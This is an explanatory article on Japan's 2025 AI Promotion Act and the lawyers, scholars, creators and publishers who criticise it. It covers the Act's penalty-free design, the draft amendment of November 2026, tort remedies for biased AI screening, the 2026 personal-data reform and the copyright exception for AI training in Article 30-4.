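# Japanese critics of the AI Promotion Act: lawyers, scholars, creators and publishers

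## What the AI Promotion Act requires, and how it is being revised

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's general law on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025 as the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, and it took full effect on 1 September. It sets policy for the government and imposes no penalties on companies. Lawyers, legal scholars, creators, and newspaper and book publishers object that people harmed by AI, or whose work and data are used in it, have little protection and no practical remedy.

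The critics object to both the AI Promotion Act and the rules around it, above all Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which lets developers train AI on works without permission, and the personal information law, which the Diet amended in July 2026. In November 2026 the government outlined a revision that would add penalties to the AI Promotion Act for the first time but would not change the other rules.

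### Duties without sanctions

Most of the Act's 28 articles set tasks for the state, such as supporting research, training specialists and opening up computing facilities and data sets. Article 7 sets out the duties of companies, and covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services or otherwise uses AI in business (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025, official text on e-Gov, the government's database of laws). Such companies must try to become more efficient through AI and to create new industries. They must also cooperate with the measures that national and local governments adopt, whereas universities and the general public need only try to, but a company that refuses faces no sanction.

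Article 13 obliges the state to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. The guidelines are soft law, meaning that no court or agency can penalize anyone for ignoring them. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) wrote in its outline of the draft, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, that they are meant to encourage companies and citizens to act voluntarily. Under the outline, companies should make their systems adequately safe, be transparent enough to earn trust and, because data is the foundation of AI innovation, show consideration for stakeholders. This last point is the closest to what creators and publishers complain about.

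Article 16 requires the state to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper purposes or methods have led to an infringement of people's rights or interests, and consider what to do about them. The state then gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, and takes "other necessary measures". If a voice actor finds an AI service selling imitations of her voice, officials may study the case and advise the company to stop, but the company may decline. The Act does not entitle her to demand the study, see its results or claim compensation, so she has to go to court under another law.

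Article 3(4) of the Act, one of its basic principles, lists leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the harms that misuse of AI can encourage, and it calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI. This principle guides ministries but gives publishers no grounds to sue. Both houses of the Diet also attached supplementary resolutions to the bill, and the Cabinet Office lists these resolutions alongside the law in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Lawmakers use such resolutions to tell the government how they expect it to apply a law, but citizens cannot enforce them either.

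### Why the government chose this design

When the government drafted the bill, it worried that Japan was behind in AI and that the Japanese distrusted it. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, cited private investment in AI in 2023. The United States led with about $67.2 billion, followed by China with $7.8 billion and Britain with $3.8 billion. Japan was twelfth with about $0.7 billion, roughly a hundredth of the American figure. The summary also cited two surveys, one from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper and one from 2023 by the accounting firm KPMG.

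| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI (ministry) | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using it in their work (ministry) | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who thought existing rules made AI safe to use (KPMG) | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who thought AI needed regulation (KPMG) | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

These figures are now old, and AI use in particular has changed since. They still matter to the argument because the two KPMG rows seem at odds with a law that regulates so lightly. The Cabinet Office took those rows as proof of anxiety that a law should address by combining promotion with attention to risk. Critics can as easily read them as a demand for binding rules. According to the summary, KPMG asked only whether AI needs regulation, so the answers don't show what kind of regulation people had in mind.

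The government held that existing Japanese law already covered most cases of harm involving AI. The criminal code and industry-specific statutes apply whether or not someone uses AI, and victims can still sue for damages under the Civil Code. The new Act would supplement these laws. This approach reflected a principle in the interim report on which the government based the bill, that the government should respect businesses' initiative and regulate by law only where voluntary efforts cannot be expected to deal with the problem.

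Much therefore depends on how reliable voluntary effort is. The draft interim report assumed that Japanese companies are conscientious about obeying the law. One unexpected objection came from the electronics industry association JEITA, which pointed out that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan. JEITA thought the habits of domestic firms were a poor basis for the whole discussion, though it did not consider foreign companies less ethical.

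### The consultation of 2024–25

JEITA made that remark in a public consultation that ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The consultation was on the draft interim report of two government panels, the AI Strategy Council and its study group on the legal framework for AI. According to the panels' *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 organisations sent 340, for a total of 4,557.

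Five of the 38 represented publishers, creators or rights holders: the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (NSK), the anime and film workers' federation NAFCA, the Recording Industry Association of Japan, the music copyright society JASRAC and a film copyright association. Universal Music commented as a company. The list includes Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not the Japan Federation of Bar Associations, to which every Japanese lawyer belongs, or any association of book publishers.

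Individuals wrote most about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation. Many said that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed rules with penalties. They wanted developers to disclose their training data, because AI was producing imitations of works used without permission, and they wanted watermarks or similar measures against fake images that defame people or sexualise children. Some asked for rights holders to sit on the panels that design the rules. One commenter wrote that people in Japan are less ready to sue than Americans, and that many victims would put up with the damage because of the cost of a lawsuit.

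NAFCA argued that generative AI cannot exist without training data, so the report should count the people who supply that data among its main actors. It also asked the panels to list the use of a person's voice without consent in pornography or defamation as a typical risk, and to consider a new right against it. NAFCA argued that existing protection is based on the commercial value of famous names and would not cover ordinary people.

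Officials answered most comments, both supportive and critical, with a stock reply that they had taken note of the opinion, sometimes adding that it would inform future policy. NAFCA's proposal on voices received only this reply. On data suppliers, the panels kept to their three main actors (developers, providers and users) and noted that the text already mentioned suppliers as people to bear in mind.

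The call for penalties led the panels to make changes, but not to add penalties. They added that the government would consider non-binding guidelines on reducing harmful outputs, sharing information about an AI system's risks and being appropriately transparent about training data. They also inserted examples of existing laws that already deal with misuse, including the criminal code, though the people calling for binding rules had described these laws as inadequate. The panels left open the possibility of such rules by pointing to a passage under which the state should examine the need to regulate AI likely to cause grave harm to basic rights.

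The totals are not a reliable measure of public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and those with a grievance had more reason to comment on a draft report. The totals also count comments rather than respondents. Individuals made more than two comments each on average, and organisations about nine. The secretariat edited some of the texts, selected which to publish as the main opinions, and classed senders as individuals if it could not identify them as organisations. It did not count how many comments were in favour and how many were against. The consultation does show that officials had received these objections several months before the Diet voted.

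They also heard the opposite case from the Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, which wrote that promoting innovation was the most urgent task and that penalties could make companies shrink from research. It wanted regulation to rely on duties and responsibilities without penalties, with soft law as the basis and as little hard law as possible. Its best example was credit scoring. The European Union treats AI that judges a borrower's creditworthiness as high-risk, but Japan already regulates such decisions through its laws on instalment sales and moneylending, so the association argued that a further AI law would add a burden without closing a gap. This argument is persuasive for lending but weaker where no industry statute exists, as in the voice actor's case. The association also conceded that start-ups with few staff may not know whether they are complying with soft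 law, because each company must judge for itself how to comply.

### The draft amendment of November 2026

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any measures that prove necessary. A working group under the Cabinet Office began that review on 28 October 2026. Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren; none comes from a creators' or publishers' body.

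Some members criticised Article 16 early on. 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), citing the minutes in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), reports that one member called the article's voluntary collection of information effective in some places and ineffective in others. Another pointed out that the article applies only after an infringement has happened, so the state cannot demand a report when harm is merely likely. The group's outline of 18 November went further. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), it recorded that some companies had not cooperated with the state's inquiries under Article 16. The government's own advisers had thus documented a failure of the voluntary approach that critics had predicted, although the outline names neither the companies nor the inquiries, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

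Their remedy is deliberately narrow. The working group's secretariat saw a strong need for hard law only where an AI system above a certain level of performance poses one of three specified risks. These are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes serious social disorder.

The new rules would cover a provider if its AI could play a central part in such harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. They would apply equally to foreign and domestic providers, as SoftBank, Fujitsu, NAFCA and the consumer counsellors' association had all requested in the consultation. The group would consider exempting specialised systems with little risk, and it was wary of placing the same duties on companies that merely build another firm's AI into their own products. It has not yet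 set the performance threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is 10^26.

Providers within the scope would have to take measures to keep their AI safe. For example, the AI would have to refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and the provider would have to prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers, according to *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家 [IT Home], 2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Providers would also have to report serious harm to the government and answer its requests for information.

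If officials found the safety measures inadequate, they would first issue a recommendation. A provider that ignored it would receive an order, and one that defied the order would face a penalty. Failure to report would also be punishable. Neglecting safety would not in itself be an offence under the amendment. The working group calls this arrangement "indirect" penalties. It seems to be a retreat, because on 22 October Jung (정) (2026), in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*, citing the newspaper Yomiuri, reported that the government was still considering fines for companies that were careless about preventing cyberattacks.

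The working group heard from companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were insufficient and backed clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and against any duties that providers must meet before releasing a system. SB Intuitions, a Japanese firm, wanted reports limited to what their purpose requires. Nihon Jiji Shimbun noted that much of the outline overlaps with the companies' proposals, including its attention to trade secrets and its aim of matching foreign rules.

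Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a draft bill on 27 November. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, but the 2025 Act applies unchanged until the Diet passes it. The working group's outline set no amounts for the penalties. Writing on a Pakistani technology site, Faisal puts them at up to 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals, and expects the bill in the ordinary session of 2027 (*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). Those details need confirmation from an official text.

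The critics gain little from the revision. The working group rejected a law covering AI risks in general as "not appropriate" and saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI. Copyright infringement, misuse of personal data and defamation by deepfake are still left to existing laws and soft law. Reports of serious incidents would go to the government, but nothing in the outline would let an injured person read them or bring a claim based on them.

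## Seeking redress for harm and refusing the use of personal data: lawyers and scholars

Suppose a woman applies for a job and an AI tool that scores applications rejects her. She suspects that the tool rates women lower than men, but all she has is a rejection email. Under the AI Promotion Act, she cannot demand an explanation or compensation, and no authority has to hear her complaint. Officials may study such cases under Article 16 and advise the employer, but they would first have to learn of hers, and the employer may ignore their advice.

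Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, sat on the government's study group on the legal framework for AI. In a March 2025 talk, *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, before the Diet passed the bill, he called AI screening of job applicants inaccurate, opaque and unaccountable. In one of his examples, a tool predicts success at work for anyone named Jared who played lacrosse in high school. Such a tool has found a correlation in old data, but nobody has shown a causal link, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the vendor treats it as a trade secret.

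Hirano took one precedent from Houston, where the school district dismissed teachers whom an algorithm had rated lowest. The vendor kept the source code secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal court found that scores the teachers could not reproduce would deny them due process. However, the American constitution requires due process from public employers such as the district, not from private ones. The case is a good argument for a right to an explanation, but it would not help the applicant much even in the United States.

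Hirano was more an insider with a specific worry about the bill than an opponent of it. He linked the worry to Article 16, which covers inappropriate methods of using AI as well as improper purposes, so the state may study hiring tools. He contrasted Japan with the European Union, which strictly regulates AI in hiring and in principle bans systems that infer people's emotions at work.

### Suing under general tort law

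The applicant can still sue for damages under Article 709 of the Civil Code, Japan's general tort provision. She would have to prove that the employer or the tool's developer intentionally or negligently infringed a legally protected interest, and that this caused her damage. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out how these requirements might apply to AI in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026). The guidance does not bind the courts and has no example about hiring. Its closest example is about renting a home, an imperfect comparison because hiring has its own rules, including a statutory ban on sex discrimination in recruitment.

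In METI's example, a nationwide landlord uses an AI that scores prospective tenants. The developer has trained it to put too much weight on income and type of employment, so it treats women much less favourably than men, which tenant screening does not require. The developer knows this and tells nobody. One of the landlord's employees vaguely senses that rejections of women have risen unnaturally since the company began using the AI, but follows its scores anyway. METI thinks both companies may be liable, because the landlord could have asked about bias or let a person decide, and the developer should have reduced the bias or disclosed it.

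To reach that result, a court would first ask whether the rejection infringed the woman's rights. Landlords are free to choose their tenants, and a refusal is unlawful only if it lacks "social acceptability". Because it is hard to tell why an AI rejected a particular person, METI would start from statistics about groups. For example, an AI might correctly approve 80% of the men who deserve approval but only 60% of the women. If sex turned out to be a main factor, the court would consider how much it matters to the transaction, how badly the refusal hurts the applicant, and whether the landlord had a rational purpose and used appropriate means. A procedure for contesting the result would count in the landlord's favour, which gives companies a reason to offer one but doesn't oblige them to.

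The job applicant has none of these statistics. She cannot work out the rates for men and women from her own rejection, and the employer and the developer hold the data. She can ask the court to order them to produce documents, but they may object that the documents contain trade secrets, and the court would then weigh the harm of disclosure against her need for the evidence. In some medical and environmental cases, Japanese courts have presumed negligence to ease the plaintiff's burden. METI regards this as an exception that courts cannot simply extend to AI.

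An AI may also treat applicants unfairly without any company being negligent. In METI's second case, the developer tested for bias and found no cause for concern. Later, people who shared political beliefs about work and often changed jobs settled in one area, and the AI learned to treat an address there as a risk. METI would not consider the companies negligent for failing to foresee this. They could become liable once monitoring showed the bias, or should have shown it, but an applicant rejected by the AI before then would probably get nothing.

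Causation is even harder to prove. If 200 people applied for one post, even a fair tool would have rejected 199 of them, so proof of bias does not prove that this woman lost the job because of it. Japanese courts require a "high degree of probability" rather than scientific certainty, and statistics can help establish it. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that X-rays had caused a patient's skin cancer, partly because of a statistical correlation. In some lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, lower courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability that the plaintiff had the disease. METI expects this method to have little application to AI.

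### Disagreement among the ministry's experts

METI based the guidance on four meetings of a study group of ten experts, mostly law professors, with the bar federation as an observer. The consultancy みずほリサーチ＆テクノロジーズ (Mizuho Research & Technologies) (2026), which helped run the group, summarized the meetings in *令和7年度技術開発調査等推進事業 調査報告書* without naming the speakers.

The experts disagreed about how far a company should answer for a system whose workings it cannot inspect. One argued that a company using a black box's output without changing it could be expected to take responsibility for what happens inside. At the last meeting, someone said more bluntly that a landlord who adopts an AI's output should be liable for it. Either view would have spared the applicant much of her difficulty. Under the guidance, liability instead depends mainly on whether the company took reasonable steps to check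 that the model was fair overall, which is easier on careful companies but leaves the victim with more to prove.

She would find more support on causation. One expert thought a court could infer from experience that a skewed data set had produced a discriminatory result, and that the developer might then have to rebut the inference.

Some of the experts' remarks are close to the critics' arguments. One noted that when people merely suspect that an AI has treated them unfairly, this rarely becomes a public issue, and that the group should consider how such problems come to light, for instance through whistleblowers or social media. Another said that if many landlords used the same platform, a single low score could shut someone out of much of the market. The expert added that the victim would struggle to sue the developer directly, and that any solution would have to include public regulation.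 The same could happen to a job applicant if employers shared a screening tool.

### Nakayama, Wang and Yokoyama on the Act

A few months before METI published its guidance, Keita Nakayama of Waseda University objected in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025) that the Act provides no general framework for deciding whether the developer, the business or the owner is responsible when an AI product injures someone. He was thinking of physical harm from products such as medical robots and self-driving cars, though he acknowledged that specialists in those fields were already discussing the issue. METI's guidance answers part of this objection, but only as an expert opinion on existing law.

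Nakayama accepted the government's main argument that leaving out penalties helps to protect Japanese research and competitiveness. But he thought the Act could also hold back innovation, because companies cannot tell from it where the legal limits are or what they have to watch for. He nevertheless welcomed the Act as a legal basis for government action where Japan had previously relied on soft law, and he expected it to influence the laws of particular industries.

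Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi M. Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo are more sympathetic to the Japanese strategy. Their review appeared in *Risk Sciences*, and the journal's publisher, KeAi, summarised it in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026). They argue that voluntary rules can constrain companies in Japan, where ministries have long steered business through non-binding recommendations and companies care about compliance and reputation. But they say voluntary compliance protects people poorly against rare, high-impact events, and a law built around promotion may make it harder to regulate later, although the yearly revision of the government's AI plan leaves some room to adjust.

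The applicant's problem is different because rejections are common and each is minor. Reputational pressure affects an employer only if people find out what its software does, so the Japanese mechanism is likely to work better for a scandal reported in the newspapers than for a slight, steady bias in a scoring tool.

Defenders of the Act can reply that flexible rules and existing laws already cover her. The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *グローバルビジネスと人権*, warns companies against doing nothing just because the Act has no penalties, since the guidelines set the standard of conduct in practice. Those guidelines could matter in her lawsuit, but they would help the employer more directly. According to METI, following them may reduce a company's risk of liability, but ignoring them is not in itself a breach of its duty of care. The draft amendment of November 2026 would not change her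 position, because it concerns powerful AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, terrorism or serious social disorder.

### Patient records without consent

In the second example, a hospital wants to give its patients' records to a company that will train an AI on them. The personal information law (APPI) governs this transfer, not the AI Promotion Act. 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), a legislator's office, writes in a briefing on the reform that the law has required consent, with limited exceptions.

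On 10 July 2026 the Diet added the statistics exception, which will let the hospital hand over the records without consent for making statistics, including AI development that qualifies as making statistics. In *個人情報保護法ニュースNo19 令和8年改正法案 国会審議状況*, a summary of the debates, the lawyer 渡邉雅之 (Masayuki Watanabe) (2026) reports that the government confirmed the exception could cover unpublished medical histories, even with names and addresses attached. The hospital cannot use the exception yet. 渡邉 explains in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* that most of the amendment takes effect on a date the government sets by order, within two years of promulgation on 17 July 2026.

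In a statement that the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) quotes, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator behind the bill, justified the reform by the growing demand for data. It acknowledged that the risk of unlawful handling was growing too. Businesses had asked for the reform. The business federation Keidanren (2025) welcomed the review in its comments to the commission, but wanted it to avoid an excessive burden on companies.

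The exception requires the hospital and the developer to sign a written agreement and to publish their names and what they intend to make, in advance and for as long as the arrangement lasts. The developer may not use the records for anything else, and the law restricts passing them on. If the parties don't meet these conditions, the transfer may be unlawful for lack of consent. What they make must also describe general trends and have no link to particular people. A developer could look for patterns in thousands of scans, but could not use the records to score individual patients or aim advertising at them.

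In the Diet, the Centrist Reform Alliance (中道改革連合), an opposition party, repeatedly asked that hospitals remove names and addresses first. The minister in charge refused to make this a general rule. He answered that removing names from structured data is easy, but that much data is unstructured and the burden on hospitals would be heavy. A hospital would still break the law if it carelessly passed on names that were obviously unnecessary and easy to delete. Patients therefore have the least protection in records where names are hardest to remove, such as doctors' free-text notes.

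The party also complained that the new exception in the general law is open to companies without certification, whereas a special law on medical data allows only certified operators to handle it. The government replied that requiring certification would restrict entry and defeat the purpose of the reform. But a parliamentary secretary at the health ministry conceded that a transfer under the exception does not automatically excuse a breach of doctors' duty of confidentiality. Meeting the exception's conditions would be one factor among several, so a cautious hospital may keep asking for consent.

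An expert witness objected on technical grounds that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, does not anonymise the data. An attacker might reconstruct records from the model or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The government answered that the law requires developers to process the data until they no longer concern individuals, which makes the risk extremely low. It added that the commission would demand measures against reconstruction. The government was assuming that a trained model can meet the law's standard, which the witness disputed.

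The commission will have to settle the matter in its rules. 渡邉 expects them to favour deleting or disguising sensitive details before training, as the commission asked OpenAI to do in June 2023. If he is right, patients will be safer than the statute suggests, but only through rules and guidelines that the commission can change more easily than the Diet can change a law.

### The bar federation's demands

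The bar federation published its opinion on 16 April 2026, nine days after the cabinet approved the bill. The opinion concerns personal data, not the AI Promotion Act. The federation wanted better protection against leaks, a right for people to have the use of their data stopped even when that use is lawful, and a narrower exception for statistics, with rules on the resulting data. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom, a progressive lawyers' group, also protested.

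The Diet granted only part of the right to stop lawful use of personal data. People will be able to demand that a company stop using data on their facial features even if the company is using it lawfully, and the amendment eases the conditions for such demands by people under 16. An adult patient gets no comparable right over her medical records. She may learn from the published notice that her hospital is passing them on, but she cannot withdraw them merely because she objects. The job applicant could use the new right if the employer's tool had stored her facial features from a video interview, but doing so would not reverse her rejection.

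The amendment introduces the APPI's first administrative fines, but they do not cover leaks caused by poor security. The commission will be able to fine companies for violations such as unlawful transfers or using records outside the purpose of the exception. The company must have failed to take reasonable care, and the case must meet further conditions, such as involving more than 1,000 people. A developer could therefore be fined for using the hospital's records for advertising, but not for losing them to hackers through lax security. The Japanese Communist Party objected that most serious leaks come from security failures. The government replied that these range from deliberate acts to carelessness and that a suitable fine would be hard to calculate. It called the system a "small start" and promised to examine it in the review due every three years.

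PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) points out that foreign companies must also comply if they handle data on people in Japan while serving customers there. The government admitted that it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country.

Nine consumer groups had protested on 30 April that the bill retreated from a 2024 expert report. According to a summary published by the government's Consumer Commission, 消費者委員会 (2026), that report had left open the possibility of fines for security failures and had called it essential that qualified consumer organisations be able to seek injunctions. The government dropped both the fines and the injunctions.

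Each house attached a 14-point supplementary resolution, and 渡邉's firm, 三宅法律事務所, reprinted both in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (2026). The lower house asked for reliable measures against identifying people by matching data sets, for notices that patients can easily find, and for the commission to monitor how companies use the exception. In the same point, it warned against narrowing the concept of statistics, a warning that conflicts with the bar federation's third demand. It also wanted the government to keep considering injunctions and collective redress, but for now a patient who suffers harm has to bring her own case.

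## Refusing the use of a work for AI training: Article 30-4 and its critics

Copyright normally lets an author or publisher forbid others to copy a work. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act removes that power when a developer copies works to train an AI, and the owner's refusal alone does not restore it. The AI Promotion Act did not change the article, so newspapers, book publishers and creators direct most of their complaints about training at copyright law.

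According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the exception in Article 30-4 covers commercial use, allows developers to pass works on to others, and does not require lawful access to those works. In the European Union, by contrast, owners can opt out of commercial data mining by reserving their rights.

### Three tests for a paid archive

Suppose a newspaper sells access to an archive of its old articles, and a developer copies the archive without permission to train a language model. A court would allow this under Article 30-4 only if the copying was not meant to let someone enjoy the articles, went no further than the developer needed, and would not "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The quoted phrase comes from the proviso, a limit in the article's opening clause.

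Enjoyment here means reading, watching or hearing a work for what it expresses. Article 30-4 gives data analysis as an example of a use that does not have this purpose, and AI training counts as data analysis. Lawmakers reasoned that people pay for works to enjoy them, so a newspaper does not lose a paying reader when a computer only analyses one of its articles.

Japan adopted an earlier version of the exception in 2009. Tatsuhiro Ueno (2024) writes in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that it was the first country to do so. That version did not cover databases compiled for data analysts. In 2018 the Diet replaced it with Article 30-4, which permits more kinds of use and has the general proviso instead of the database exclusion.

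In its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (NSK) recalled that the debate in 2018 was mostly about helping Japanese search engines. It said the government had given no indication that AI could produce new expressive works and threaten rights holders. That claim is a little overstated, because the government's intellectual property plan for 2016 had already discussed works that AI generates by itself. But the plan fell well short of warning newspapers that chatbots would one day compete with them.

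### How the 2024 guidance applies the tests

The Agency for Cultural Affairs published its interpretation of the article in March 2024. It wanted to address concerns "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate", as it explains in the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. A subcommittee of law professors, practising lawyers and a judge prepared the text, and the public submitted 24,938 comments on the draft.

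The guidance does not bind the courts. A comment on Meiji University's website, *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (2024), argued that the draft went too far into hypothetical cases and that judges should interpret such a flexible provision when real disputes reach them.

The developer in the example would say that it has no enjoyment purpose because it only extracts patterns from the articles. The subcommittee would accept this if the developer had no other purpose. But if the developer also means to make the model reproduce the articles' original expression, for instance by deliberately overtraining it, it also has an enjoyment purpose and Article 30-4 no longer applies. A few outputs that resemble the articles would not normally prove such a purpose, though "remarkably" frequent ones could help prove it. Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the subcommittee, had warned that without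 the word "remarkably", developers might feel obliged to prevent frequent resemblance to rely on Article 30-4.

In its November 2023 opinion, *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見*, the newspaper association NSK argued that developers train generative AI to satisfy users' intellectual needs, so it is a stretch to call the purpose "non-enjoyment". The commercial broadcasters' association similarly insisted, in its April 2026 comments on a draft government code, that developers should not use works without permission if people may enjoy the AI's output.

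Both associations focus on the output, whereas the subcommittee focused on the copied work. A developer who hopes that people will enjoy a model's new stories does not necessarily intend them to enjoy the articles copied to train it. The subcommittee's reading fits the wording better, since Article 30-4 refers to thoughts or sentiments expressed "in that work". The newspaper would therefore probably lose the argument about enjoyment unless it could show that the developer meant the model to repeat its articles.

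The amount of copying is less contentious. Deep learning needs a great deal of data, and the subcommittee did not consider copying many works excessive in itself.

The newspaper's best chance is the proviso, under which the subcommittee would ask whether the copying competes with the market for the work or blocks a future way of selling it. The clearest case is a developer who copies, without paying, a database that its owner sells in a form ready for data analysis. NSK puts its members' archives in this category. It pointed out in May 2023 that newspapers had long sold databases of past articles and had recently begun to sell article data for AI development.

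The subcommittee thought the proviso could also apply if the developer did not use the archive but collected the same articles from the newspaper's public website. It might apply if the newspaper sells the data through an API, which lets other companies' software fetch it, and the developer copies the website in bulk to avoid paying.

The exception might also not apply if the newspaper blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, with a password or with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The block alone is not enough, because a copyright exception exists to allow use without the owner's consent. But together with a record of selling or licensing such databases, it may show that the newspaper plans to sell one containing the website's articles. A developer who gets around the block would then be harming a future sale. The subcommittee gave the *New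 York Times* and the *Financial Times* as examples of newspapers that both block crawlers and license their data.

Ueno reads this part of the guidance narrowly. The newspaper must have been creative in selecting or arranging the articles in its archive, and the archive must be organised for data analysis. Offering licences for an ordinary article database is not enough. The developer must also have copied enough to reproduce the creative selection. Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, not in the individual articles, so a freelance columnist who kept the copyright in her columns would gain nothing if the newspaper won. The subcommittee spelled out this limit after Ueno repeatedly asked for it.

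Satoshi Narihara of Kyushu University takes a view more favorable to newspapers. In *生成 AI とメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (2025), he writes that the proviso would probably apply if a newspaper sells its articles as a database and someone copies that database for analysis. He does not add Ueno's conditions, so it is uncertain whether the proviso applies in this example. A newspaper that sells data sets formatted for machines is in a fairly strong position, but one that sells only a searchable archive for readers may not be.

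If the newspaper won, it could ask the court to stop the copying, and to award damages if the developer was at least negligent. It might also get its articles removed from data sets for future training. It usually could not have the finished model destroyed, because the subcommittee thinks a trained model is in most cases not a copy of the works.

### What the newspapers want

NSK has asked for rule changes since 2023, and its demands have become more specific. In May 2023 it complained that "Restrictions on commercial use and opt-out as in the EU were not established" in Japan. It wanted developers to disclose whose content they had used, but otherwise asked the government only to "hasten institutional measures to make generative AI harmonize with society".

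By November 2023 NSK was asking the government to revise Article 30-4. It wanted owners at least to be able to refuse training, or developers to have to obtain permission. Until then, it wanted the government to clarify the proviso and the meaning of non-enjoyment. The guidance did so four months later, but its interpretation of enjoyment was unfavourable to the newspapers. In December 2024 NSK again asked for developers to obtain rights holders' consent, this time also arguing that unregulated data collection helps false information to spread, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Newspaper body submits public comment to Japanese government* (2024).

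The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (June 2025) was firmer about how companies should behave. It said that for anyone who wants to use or train on news, "getting permission from rights holders is the proper course of action", and that where a site has set up robots.txt, "AI businesses must comply with it for both training and utilization". The association conceded that Article 30-4 contains no explicit right to opt out and urged the government and the Diet to create a system of protection quickly.

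In November 2025 it also commented on the basic plan and guidelines under the AI Promotion Act. It called new legislation urgent, criticised the plan for stressing the development and use of AI too heavily, and complained that it had been given less than a week to comment. In a second set of comments on 11 December, it welcomed a passage in the draft guidelines against using a strong market position to collect data unfairly, and asked the government to confirm that this covers crawlers that collect articles without a contract. Even if the government confirmed this, the passage would not be legally binding.

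Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI* (2025) reports that on 23 December NSK asked for a duty under copyright law to respect a news outlet's refusal of the use of its content. NSK complained that "there is no end to generative AI services that use content without permission".

Such a duty would be weaker than a general requirement of consent, because developers could still train on the work of anyone who had not refused. The difference is small for the big newspapers. NSK says that its members' major news sites already use robots.txt, so developers would have to ask them for permission. The difference matters more to an illustrator who posts her drawings on a social network whose settings she cannot control.

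The duty has a precedent in Japanese law. Article 47-5 of the Copyright Act lets search and analysis services show small parts of works, but its implementing rules withdraw this permission if the owner has forbidden collection through robots.txt. NSK is in effect asking the Diet to extend this rule to AI training.

### Book publishers, creators and Sora 2

In April 2026 the associations of book, magazine and digital publishers presented *プリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）について*, their comments on the draft code, to a government panel. They want developers of commercial AI, as a rule, to license works before training on them. They also said Japan should bear in mind Europe's opt-out, a more modest arrangement.

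They cited a report by Britain's Publishers Association as evidence that licensing works. According to the report, there was an established market for AI licences, and the number of participating publishers was expected to almost double in 2026. But the report comes from an industry that sells these licences, and it prominently features big academic publishers, which can license far more easily than a novelist can. In Japan, the book publishers' association is only now drafting AI clauses for the model contract between authors and publishers.

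They also demanded that AI companies disclose how they check their training data for pirated copies. The subcommittee had told developers to strictly refrain from collecting data from sites they know to be pirate sites. It concluded that collecting data from such sites makes a developer more likely to be liable if the model later produces infringing copies, but did not conclude that it takes the training outside Article 30-4.

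Manga and anime companies had a more immediate grievance with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. When it launched in October 2025, users flooded social media with clips, some of which closely resembled well-known works. According to the joint statement *生成AI時代の創作と権利のあり方に関する共同声明* (2025), OpenAI let users generate and publish such material unless the rights holder had explicitly opted out. Seventeen publishers, including Kodansha, Shogakukan and Kadokawa, signed the statement on 31 October with the Association of Japanese Animations and the Japan Cartoonists Association.

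The signatories say that this reverses the basic rule of copyright, that a work may be used only after its owner gives permission. They want AI companies to seek consent (opt-in) for training and for generating and publishing outputs, to be open about their training data, and to pay fairly for any licensed use. OpenAI's head had suggested on social media that the company would move to opt-in, but the signatories could not confirm that this was company policy.

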